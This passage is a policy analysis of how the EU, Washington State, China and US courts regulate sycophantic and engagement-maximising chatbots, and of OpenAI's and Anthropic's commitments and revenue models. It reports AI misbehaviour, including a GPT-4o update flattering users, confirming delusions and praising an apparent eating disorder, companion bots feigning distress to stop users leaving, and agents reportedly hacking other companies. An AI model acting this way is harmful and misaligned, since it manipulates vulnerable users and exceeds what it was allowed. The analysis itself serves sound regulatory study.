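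The reply about hunger closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a wellness chatbot that encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The Commission considers that chatbot banned if some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, even if its provider intended neither the advice nor the harm. The user who received the reply about hunger was only pretending to have an eating disorder, but the ban could still apply because it also covers harm that is reasonably likely.

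For the other replies, the technique is open to dispute. Flattery is hardly subliminal, since anyone can read it. "Deceptive" describes replies that confirmed a delusion better than vague praise for a business idea. The most promising argument is that the model learned to flatter by exploiting its users' feedback. OpenAI's provisional diagnosis supports this, and an authority could ask the company to retrain the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and to disclose the weights of its reward signals. If the flattery largely disappeared without the ratings, OpenAI would struggle to call the behaviour incidental.

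It would be harder to show that the flattery impaired people's decisions. The jokes that users shared suggest that the average user was not fooled, although participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not seem to recognise flattery. Those experiments are good evidence that approval can change people's intentions, but they did not compare the April update with the previous version. Naveed and Fain also found no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions. An authority would do better to concentrate on users with eating disorders or delusions, whom the guidelines allow it to consider individually.

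OpenAI could collect better evidence because it ran an A/B test before launch. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 users have a serious crisis connected with their conversations in a normal week, and a new version raises this to 3. In a trial with 100,000 users in each group, about 20 people would have a crisis with the old version and 30 with the new one. A gap of ten could easily be chance, since random variation alone would typically produce one of about seven. With a million users in each group, the figures would be about 200 and 300, and that gap would be far too large to explain by chance. Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time, the same increase would mean 50,000 more crises a week.

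These rates are invented, but they show that a small trial could miss serious harm caused by a version, even if the company tracked crises as well as thumbs-ups. The guidelines require only a plausible causal link, so an authority could act on weaker evidence than this. The company would reply that outside events cause many crises, and the Commission accepts that a provider is not responsible for changes in a user's life that it could not foresee.

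Foreseeability also affects how OpenAI's precautions would be judged. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards before launch and encourages them to follow industry standards. OpenAI could point to its other tests and its quick withdrawal of the update, but it had not tested for sycophancy and launched the update despite its own testers' doubts. Its written principle against sycophancy would be evidence of care, but also proof that it had foreseen the behaviour. On these facts, OpenAI would struggle to show that its precautions were adequate.

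The ban is weakest against milder sycophancy, such as that of the version OpenAI restored. Slightly too much encouragement for hundreds of millions of people might do more total damage than a few days of absurd flattery. But the Commission requires the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and excludes minor influence on their decisions. The ban therefore applies most clearly to the worst replies of a model that OpenAI withdrew within a week because users complained. Consumer protection law, which has no threshold of significant harm, may be a better way to deal with milder cases.

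### Exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban still requires distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to identify a technique or show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired. The provision is therefore well suited to engagement-driven behaviour, at least for the people it covers.

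Several of the European Commission's examples concern children. One is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, and another is a system that simulates emotional responses so that children become unhealthily attached to it and spend more time with it. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach when the harm to groups such as children is uncertain. It accepts that companies may pursue engagement in ways that respect children's autonomy and safety.

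Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities. The Commission explains that anyone can experience it, so it isn't a specific social or economic situation, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The list also omits gullibility and overdependence, traits of the simulated users whom the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues singled out. Neither trait is an age, a disability or a social situation, so an authority would have to prove a technique under Article 5(1)(a).

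The GPT-4o update raises a different question, whether the model exploited anyone. It seems to have amplified whatever users expressed, without singling out people with disabilities. The Commission says that a biased system that inadvertently harms a disadvantaged group is not automatically exploiting it, but is if the company knows the system unlawfully discriminates, is aware of the likely harm and fails to correct it. By analogy, a company that left a model online after learning that it was encouraging delusions in people with a mental illness would be in a much worse legal position than one that withdrew it.

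### Enforcement in Europe

IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*, citing the Commission's information service, reports that authorities gained the power to enforce the prohibitions on 2 August 2026, more than 15 months after the update appeared. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines. National authorities supervise other AI systems. Separately from the ban, providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm from manipulation.

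Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a national authority. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that whistleblowers now also have a confidential tool. This tool could matter a good deal in cases like this one, because much of what outsiders know about the doubts inside OpenAI came from employees who talked to a newspaper.

By mid-October 2026, no investigation or fine under the manipulation ban had become public. The AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) says this was because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covered such hacking.

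### Washington's list of eight techniques

Washington's House Bill 2225, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators of companion chatbots to take "reasonable measures" against "manipulative engagement techniques". These are techniques that cause a chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", including:

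- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
- "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use";
- imitating a romantic partnership;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- statements designed to isolate users from family and friends or make them rely only on the chatbot for emotional support;
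- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults;
- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases as a way to keep the relationship going.

These duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or directs the chatbot to minors. Adults get other protections, including a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes most customer-service bots, game characters, smart speakers and narrow educational tools. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations, so it would probably qualify, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

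The list covers some behaviour that researchers have found in companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues recorded chatbots in several apps claiming that leaving would hurt them, which clearly falls under the item on simulated distress. The reply that kept people longest in their experiment, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", may count as discouraging a break, but this is less clear. The word "including" means the law can also cover techniques that are not listed, but only if they prolong an emotional relationship, and curiosity can keep people in a conversation without one.

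The list includes praise, but whether the law covers praise learned in training depends on the word "designed". Nobody at OpenAI wrote the compliments in the April update or told the model to give them. But according to employees, the company chose that version after seeing that users were more likely to come back to it daily. A court might conclude that a company that selects for return visits has designed the resulting praise to prolong use. The argument would be weaker against a company that had trained only on thumbs-ups and never looked at retention, even if its chatbot flattered just as much. The European Commission says that a system can learn a forbidden technique without anyone intending it, but the statute contains no similar statement.

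The list does not include agreement. A chatbot can tell a 15-year-old in neutral language, without praising her, that she was right to humiliate a classmate, and this violates nothing on the list unless the chatbot also isolates her or makes her dependent. An operator could therefore comply by removing effusive compliments, but this would probably not prevent the effects of approval that Cheng and colleagues measured.

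Another part of the law covers the most dangerous GPT-4o replies. For users of any age, operators must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders, and must take reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm. A reply that celebrated hunger would therefore be easier to challenge as harmful content than as a manipulative technique.

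The bill as introduced in the Washington State Legislature would have required operators to prohibit the techniques outright. Under the final wording, an operator that has taken reasonable measures may not be liable if its chatbot still flatters a child. Whether measures are reasonable could depend on whether the operator changes the training reward or only instructs the finished model, since Wei and colleagues found that penalties in the reward were much more effective than instructions. If courts accepted instructions as enough, operators could keep the reward that produces the flattery.

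A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports that private individuals can sue. But LexBlog notes that the law, unlike Oregon's similar bill, provides no statutory damages, which are fixed sums a court can award without proof of the amount lost. Their absence may discourage families from suing over a child's dependence, which is hard to express in dollars. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that California's companion law lacks Washington's and Oregon's stronger bans on manipulative engagement techniques. Washington's law was not yet in force in 2026, so it could not be enforced that year.

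Critics disagree about whether the list is too vague or too short. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, written while the bill was under discussion, objected that standards such as "excessive praise" are subjective and that companies would collect more personal data to identify minors. Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, told legislators that the list omitted the most powerful technique, a chatbot calling itself "I". El-Sayed and colleagues had included this in their own list, under anthropomorphism. A ban on it would be far easier to apply than a ban on excessive praise, since an inspector could search for the word. But it would forbid the way nearly every chatbot talks, including those that tell users the truth about their plans.

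## Laws aimed at the design goal: China, the EU and US courts

The European ban and the Washington list both depend on how a chatbot influences people, while a design-goal rule depends on what the chatbot's maker is trying to achieve. China adopted such a rule for companion chatbots in 2026, protecting adults as well as children. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to deal with risks that their design creates. In the United States, people have sued companies for making their products addictive.

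### What China's Interim Measures prohibit

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the Interim Measures for human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction", such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the rules reach providers outside China (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

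The definition in the agency's December 2025 draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) covered emotional interaction whether or not it was sustained. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text is narrower but does not define "sustained".

Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a "service goal" to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or lead users into addiction or dependence, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of all 32 articles. The rule doesn't specify a technique or require that anyone be harmed, so a start-up that planned to become its users' only friend would violate it from launch.

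The fifth item in Article 8's list of prohibited conduct has three parts: excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Translations differ on how these parts relate. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" before the last part, which would make damaging relationships an offence by itself. Latham & Watkins's translation has "and", and the Japanese translation describes a single course of conduct in which catering to users induces dependence and harms their relationships.

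The Chinese wording, reproduced in 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), lists the first two parts as equals and adds the third after a comma, with no conjunction. The next item has the same structure, and its last part is clearly a consequence of what comes before. *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also describes dependence that could distort relationships. The single-offence reading therefore seems more natural, although the wording allows either.

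The difference matters most for isolated people. A widower with no friends might come to depend on a chatbot. If the authorities must show damage to his relationships, Article 8 may not protect him, because he had none.

| Provision | What it forbids | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal | The provider's goal |
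| Article 8, item 5 | Excessive catering that induces dependence or addiction and damages relationships | Conduct and its results |
| Article 8, item 6 | Emotional manipulation and similar means of inducing unreasonable decisions | A means, a decision and harm to the user's lawful interests |
| Article 19 | Obstructing a user who wants to leave | A request to leave and continued interaction |

The Measures therefore ban a goal, a result and some techniques. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why banning the goal alone would not be enough. Nothing in the company's explanations or its employees' accounts suggests that it set out to make anyone dependent. A company in that position, if accused under Article 10, could say that it wanted satisfied users, much as it could dispute that it acted "purposefully" under the European ban. That defense would be weaker under Article 8, which mentions no purpose,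 although the company could argue that "inducing" implies one.

"Excessively catering to users" nearly defines sycophancy, and unlike the item on praise in Washington's list, it can include plain agreement. The man with the food stall might fall outside the Measures, because he uses a general assistant to discuss a business, which seems to be the exempt kind of service, and one flattering reply does not make him dependent. If his evening conversations turned into companionship, the sixth item could apply to advice that led him into an unreasonable decision. That item does not require significant harm, but an authority would have to argue that praise is a form of emotional manipulation or something similar.

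Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, and forbids it from obstructing the user by continuing the interaction. This covers the replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected from companion apps better than a list of tactics does, because a claim of hurt feelings and a hint about "one more thing" both continue the conversation, whatever emotion they appeal to. However, an app's lawyers might argue that "I think I'll log off now" doesn't count as a request to leave.

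### Duties and penalties

Providers must be able to warn users about excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. When anyone uses the service for two hours without a break, the provider must also remind them to watch the time.

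The first of these reminders may achieve little. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, advice influenced people just as much when they thought an AI had written it. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted in the *People's Daily* article *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), says that children who keep talking to a chatbot may gradually stop caring whether it is a machine and care more about getting a response.

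Providers must intervene in emergencies, such as suicide threats and major financial losses, and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like service. They must also give older users guidance and prominent warnings. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) consider the criteria for vulnerable groups too simple and would also consider a person's mental state. That could cover lonely adults, whom age limits miss.

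One provision requires a provider to get a user's separate consent before training a model on conversations that count as sensitive personal information. This could keep many intimate conversations out of the training data, but it would probably not stop a company from training on how long people stay or how often they come back.

A provider must also assess the safety of its service before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, responses to crises, hours of use, users' ages and complaints, among other things. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that it has no separate category for emotional dependence. The list also doesn't mention the reward signals used in training or the results of A/B tests. An official could learn from the assessment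 that people use an app for 90 minutes a day, but not whether the company trained it to keep them using it.

The fines are small, far below those allowed under the European ban on manipulation. If no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a provider refuses to correct a breach, or the breach is serious, they can shut the service down and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, for breaches that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. For a large Chinese company, losing the service or its place in an app store would matter far more than the fine.

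### How Chinese services responded

The largest companies closed features before anyone ordered them to. ByteDance's Doubao (about 345 million monthly users in March 2026) and Alibaba's Qwen (about 166 million) let people create AI characters and talk to them. Both announced that they would end this on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao ended it on 30 June. *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (甄, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustment" as the reason, and that the companies removed practical tools along with the companions.

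The date strongly suggests that the rules played a part. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长* (宋 and 温, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said the main reasons were the cost of complying and uncertainty about the risks, including what counts as emotional interaction. In *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026), another law professor, Zhang Linghan, said companies could not check every character their users had built, so they closed the feature to be safe. But 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線* cites an analysis that such chats used a lot of computing power and earned little, so the rules may have hastened a decision that the companies already had a commercial reason to make.

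Users had about ten days' notice. Just Security describes people mourning characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. Some parents were relieved. As with GPT-4o, ending a service that users depend on can hurt the people a rule against dependence is meant to protect. The Measures require advance notice of a closure where possible, but do not require the closure to be gradual.

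Doubao referred its users to Maoxiang, ByteDance's dedicated companion app. In Maoxiang's mode for minors, users can talk to only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. Several smaller apps introduced identity checks, and some locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports that one customer, who claimed to be a minor, complained that an app had restricted the romantic characters they had paid for. Compliance was uneven, and 冯 found that one app still offered sexualised characters after the rules took effect.

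These changes affect who can use a companion and which characters are available. A company could make all of them and still train its remaining characters to bring adults back every day. Yao similarly says that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty, because its design may still encourage people to keep talking and depend on it.

The Chinese company MiniMax has a lot of money at stake in its chatbot apps, Xingye in China and the similar Talkie abroad. 聯合新聞網's *涉向未成年人傳性暗示訊息 蘋果下架AI聊天機器人Talkie* reports that the two earned more than 60% of the company's revenue in 2024. The Measures apply to Xingye but probably not to Talkie's users in other countries, although in tests by De Freitas and colleagues, Talkie was among the apps that most often responded manipulatively when users said goodbye. Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide in November 2026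 because of what its characters wrote, rather than because users had come to depend on them, after journalists reported that the characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children.

### Systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they pose, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and they must take reasonable measures against those risks. The assessment must cover how the design of recommender systems contributes to them. The European Commission can demand internal data and explanations of algorithms, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

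The Act does not forbid any goal. A platform may keep trying to increase viewing time as long as it deals with the risks this creates, which it can do by adding safeguards. The main dispute is then whether those safeguards are adequate.

In the leading example, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design. Two months later it opened a second case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people with points for tasks such as watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back. In February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that the main app's design broke the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It considered that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users,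 and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok can contest this view before any final decision.

The Commission identified the four features by starting with the risk of compulsive use and asking which parts of this particular product contributed to it. The Act itself does not list these techniques. For a companion chatbot, the same reasoning might lead to its memory, its unprompted messages and its replies to goodbyes. But the Act covers a chatbot only if the service counts as a platform or search engine, so a companion app that simply generates replies may fall outside it.

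The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive design through consumer law. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text before it could bind any company.

### Liability in US courts

Two US trials over social media companies' responsibility for harm to young users ended in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded several million dollars to a young woman who claimed she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had accused the company of misleading users about safety and failing to protect children from sexual exploitation, according to *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety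 concerns* (Singh, 2026). Although larger, the New Mexico verdict provides less guidance on addictive design.

A negligence claim asks whether a company took reasonable care to avoid harm it could have foreseen. The jury can consider how a product's features worked together, what the company knew and whether it had a safer alternative, so it does not need a list of forbidden features. The plaintiff's lawyers can also obtain internal documents, which may reveal goals and experiments that the company would not have published.

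Liability adds the expected cost of lawsuits to the cost of a feature, so its deterrent effect depends as much on users' chance of winning as on the size of the award. In a hypothetical case, a clingier version of a chatbot earns an extra $50 million and seriously harms 1,000 users. If 5% of them win $2 million each, the company pays $100 million and would have done better to keep the old version. If only 0.5% win, it pays $10 million, and the new version is still profitable.

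That chance may be low when the harm is emotional dependence. A plaintiff must show that the product caused the harm, and the company will point to a divorce, an illness or loneliness that began earlier. People who are satisfied with a companion have no reason to sue, even if it has gradually replaced their friends. Liability also works only after somebody has been hurt, although an early verdict can warn other companies. According to Just Security, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies in September 2025, but nearly a year later this had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

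### Renamed goals

If a law forbids making dependence a goal, companies will avoid the word "dependence". Under a rule like Article 10, a company could train on whether the user kept writing, which is the label Chai used, and call it "conversation quality". It could also describe daily return visits as a measure of satisfaction or usefulness.

Renaming the product is less likely to work. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, an app sold as a work assistant may still fall under China's Measures if it remembers employees' feelings across conversations and maintains a relationship with them. The commentary's test is what the service does, including whether it contacts users to bring them back and whether it uses their attachment to increase the time or money they spend.

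Regulators could treat goals the same way. They could ask what training rewards and which results the company uses to decide whether to release a new version. A company that always releases the version with the highest user return rate is pursuing retention, even if its strategy documents call the goal something else. The second question matters because of the selection effects that Krueger and colleagues found.

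Trying to retain users is different from trying to make them dependent. A chatbot will keep more of its users if it stops making mistakes in their tax returns, but also if it persuades them that nobody else understands them. A ban on trying to increase retention would discourage both changes. Applying the rule therefore requires evidence about why people return.

### Measuring dependence well enough for a rule

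Zhang told 冯 that the greatest difficulty with the Chinese Measures is the lack of a quantified standard for when a chatbot is inducing addiction, or when a user's emotional state requires a human to step in. Without one, neither a company nor an inspector knows which users the company should warn.

Even a reasonably accurate test would misjudge many individual users. Suppose that 2% of a million users are dependent, and that a program analysing their conversations flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 16,000 people and wrongly flag 98,000, so only about one warning in seven would reach someone who is dependent. A stricter program might flag half of the dependent users and 1% of the others. About half of its warnings would be correct, but it would miss 10,000 dependent users.

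The same program could be much more useful for judging a design. Suppose the company gives a new version to another million users, chosen at random, and 3% of them become dependent. The program would flag 121,000 people in this group, compared with 114,000 in the group with the old version. A difference of 7,000 is far larger than chance would normally produce, even though most of the people flagged in both groups are not dependent. This works only if the program makes mistakes at the same rate with both versions. A chatbot trained to avoid what the program looks for would defeat it, so the company should check the result with interviews or questionnaires.

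A design-goal rule can therefore work with a less accurate measure of dependence than a duty to warn individuals can. It does require an experiment, but companies already run suitable ones when they compare versions before a launch. They would have to measure dependence as well as approval, run the trial for long enough, and show the results to a regulator. China's safety assessments cover how long people use a service, but a high figure doesn't show whether a different version would have left fewer of them dependent. The European Commission's powers to demand data are better suited to getting such comparisons, at least from the platforms they cover.

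Comparing dependence between versions takes effort, but it doesn't require anyone to recognise the technique. If officials ban techniques one by one, training could produce substitutes, as it did in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues. A ban on guilt appeals, for example, might lead to cliffhangers that work better. The comparison would measure the effect of both, along with that of any tactic that has no name yet.

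Such a comparison would also include cases where ordinary helpfulness displaces other people. Some participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues had begun asking ChatGPT for recipes instead of asking relatives. A regulator that measured contact with other people could detect this change, but would then have to decide whether to hold a company responsible for an effect it did not intend.

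## Company commitments under commercial pressure

Only the company has the data needed to compare how much dependence two versions of its chatbot cause. Until a regulator demands those data, the main limits on engagement optimization are the ones companies set themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that they don't want to hold people's attention when doing so is bad for them. Such promises resemble design-goal rules because they concern what a product is for. Their value depends on what the companies measure and how they earn money.

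### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) about three months after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. The company wrote that it wanted people to get what they came for and then go back to their lives. It said that it would not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. But it would still track whether people returned each day, week or month, because it took a return as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are also a measure of engagement, and they would count the man with the food stall as a success because he came back the next evening.

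In the same post, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also promised to change how ChatGPT handles serious personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, so that it would ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead of giving an answer. If OpenAI applied this to business plans, ChatGPT might ask the man about his permit.

OpenAI has since worded its promise more broadly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The earlier post did not cover revenue. However, the word "non-beneficial" allows OpenAI to pursue extra time that it considers good for users, just as YouTube considered watch time good for users in 2012. The commitment also covers only the model's responses. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec does not describe the whole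 product, which includes features such as memory.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a "red-line" principle that the company will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI lists the principle against sycophancy among the defaults, which users or developers can override, and not among the hard rules. A developer could therefore probably instruct one of OpenAI's models to play an admiring companion, within the company's usage policies.

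OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach the opposite of what the Spec says. The GPT-4o update is an example. According to The Decoder, the February 2025 version of the Spec called for an assistant more like "a firm sounding board" than "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI released the update two months later.

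In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid flattery and sycophancy, and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as most people would if they wanted working code and didn't want to learn programming. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The standard of endorsement on reflection is close to the distinction Kleinberg and colleagues draw between impulsive and considered preferences. It has the same difficulty, because neither the model nor the company can easily observe what a user would endorse on reflection.

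### What the companies measure

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a note on what would count as compliance. A reply passes if its median grade is 6 or 7.

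| Model | Replies that complied with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, which its users campaigned to keep, partly because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each clause is or how often it matters in practice.

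These scores cover the whole Spec, so a model's score could rise because it follows formatting instructions better, even if it flatters people as much as before. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, far too few to measure sycophancy separately. It also uses short, everyday exchanges, which would not show a chatbot gradually becoming someone's main confidant. OpenAI runs separate, more detailed tests of sycophancy, and Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations to this one.

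Outside tests can give less favourable results. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from the same generation, sided with users' stated opinions far more often than an impartial model would. This doesn't contradict GPT-5.4 Thinking's 87% compliance score, because the models and questions differ, but a reader who saw only that score would not expect it.

Evidence on emotional reliance is harder to interpret. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports that GPT-5 suggested a further response in 99% of cases when users reported mental distress. Such offers could keep a lonely person talking to a machine or keep someone in danger from being left alone. To tell which, a tester would have to read what the model offered and find out what the person did next.

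A company's managers may also use different measures from the ones it publishes. OpenAI wrote in an August post that it did not measure success by time spent. About two months later, the head of ChatGPT reportedly linked to the memo on increasing daily users. The memo's goal did not contradict the post, which had kept whether users returned daily as a measure.

### How the companies earn money

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT for $8, $20 or $200 a month, according to PPC Land. Under a flat fee, a long conversation uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue, so subscriptions give the company little reason to prolong sessions but a strong reason to keep people from cancelling. OpenAI also sells to businesses and charges software developers for use.

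Anthropic needs money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, figures that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified.

Anthropic depends much more on businesses. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, an article on the company's October 2026 filing to go public, reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, most of it from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models process. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80%. Anthropic also sells subscriptions to individuals, but MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* concluded in June that it was not building an advertising network.

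Charging by the amount of text does not remove the incentive to increase use, because a company paid this way earns more from a long answer than from a short one, whether or not the answer is flattering. Customers who had bought from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But business customers see the bill and can often check the work. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that these customers might spend less or move to cheaper models.

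### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising, and began on 9 February with adults in the United States on the free plan or the $8 Go plan. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI selects ads by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

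The ad business grew quickly. By the end of August, it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the company's October expansion brought the total to 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had tried the ads. About 60,000 were active early that month, according to an analyst's estimate cited in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI said in April it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. Reaching that total would require much faster sales than August's.

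OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to PPC Land, reports emerged in December 2025 that its models might favour sponsored content, and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, denied this when she announced the ads. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), she wrote that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful, labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers. She added that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust ahead of revenue.

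The visual separation has since weakened. AdExchanger reports that the ads first appeared in a shaded box with an obvious "sponsored" label at the top, but by October the box was gone and a less noticeable label was at the side. OpenAI replied that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad and that the ads remain distinct. A rule about techniques would work well here, because a regulator can specify a label's size and position and check them on a screen.

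Conversational ads would be harder to regulate. Simo wrote that users might soon be able to question an ad before buying, and CNA reports that OpenAI has begun testing agents sponsored by businesses. The company also wants businesses to reach users in "more native ways", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). A sponsored agent could learn to invent product details such as soft silicone, as the sales models that El and Zou trained did, even if it had no effect on ChatGPT's own answers.

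### Whether advertising recreates social media's incentives

Goutbeek argues that investors first pay for an excellent product that loses money, and once people find it hard to leave, the company begins to serve advertisers at users' expense. Advertisers want attention and accurate targeting, so the company benefits from keeping people talking and learning intimate things about them. People stayed on social media because their friends were there. Chatbot users have no such tie, but Goutbeek suggests that emotional attachment could take its place. The protests that brought GPT-4o back within days of its removal show how strong that attachment can be.

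Goutbeek also doubts that companies will keep their promises, noting that Facebook once assured users of strong control over their data. Goutbeek quotes a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as warning that ads based on people's medical fears and relationship problems could manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, nearly eight times the length of the average ChatGPT session. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets a whole day on one service against a single session on the other.

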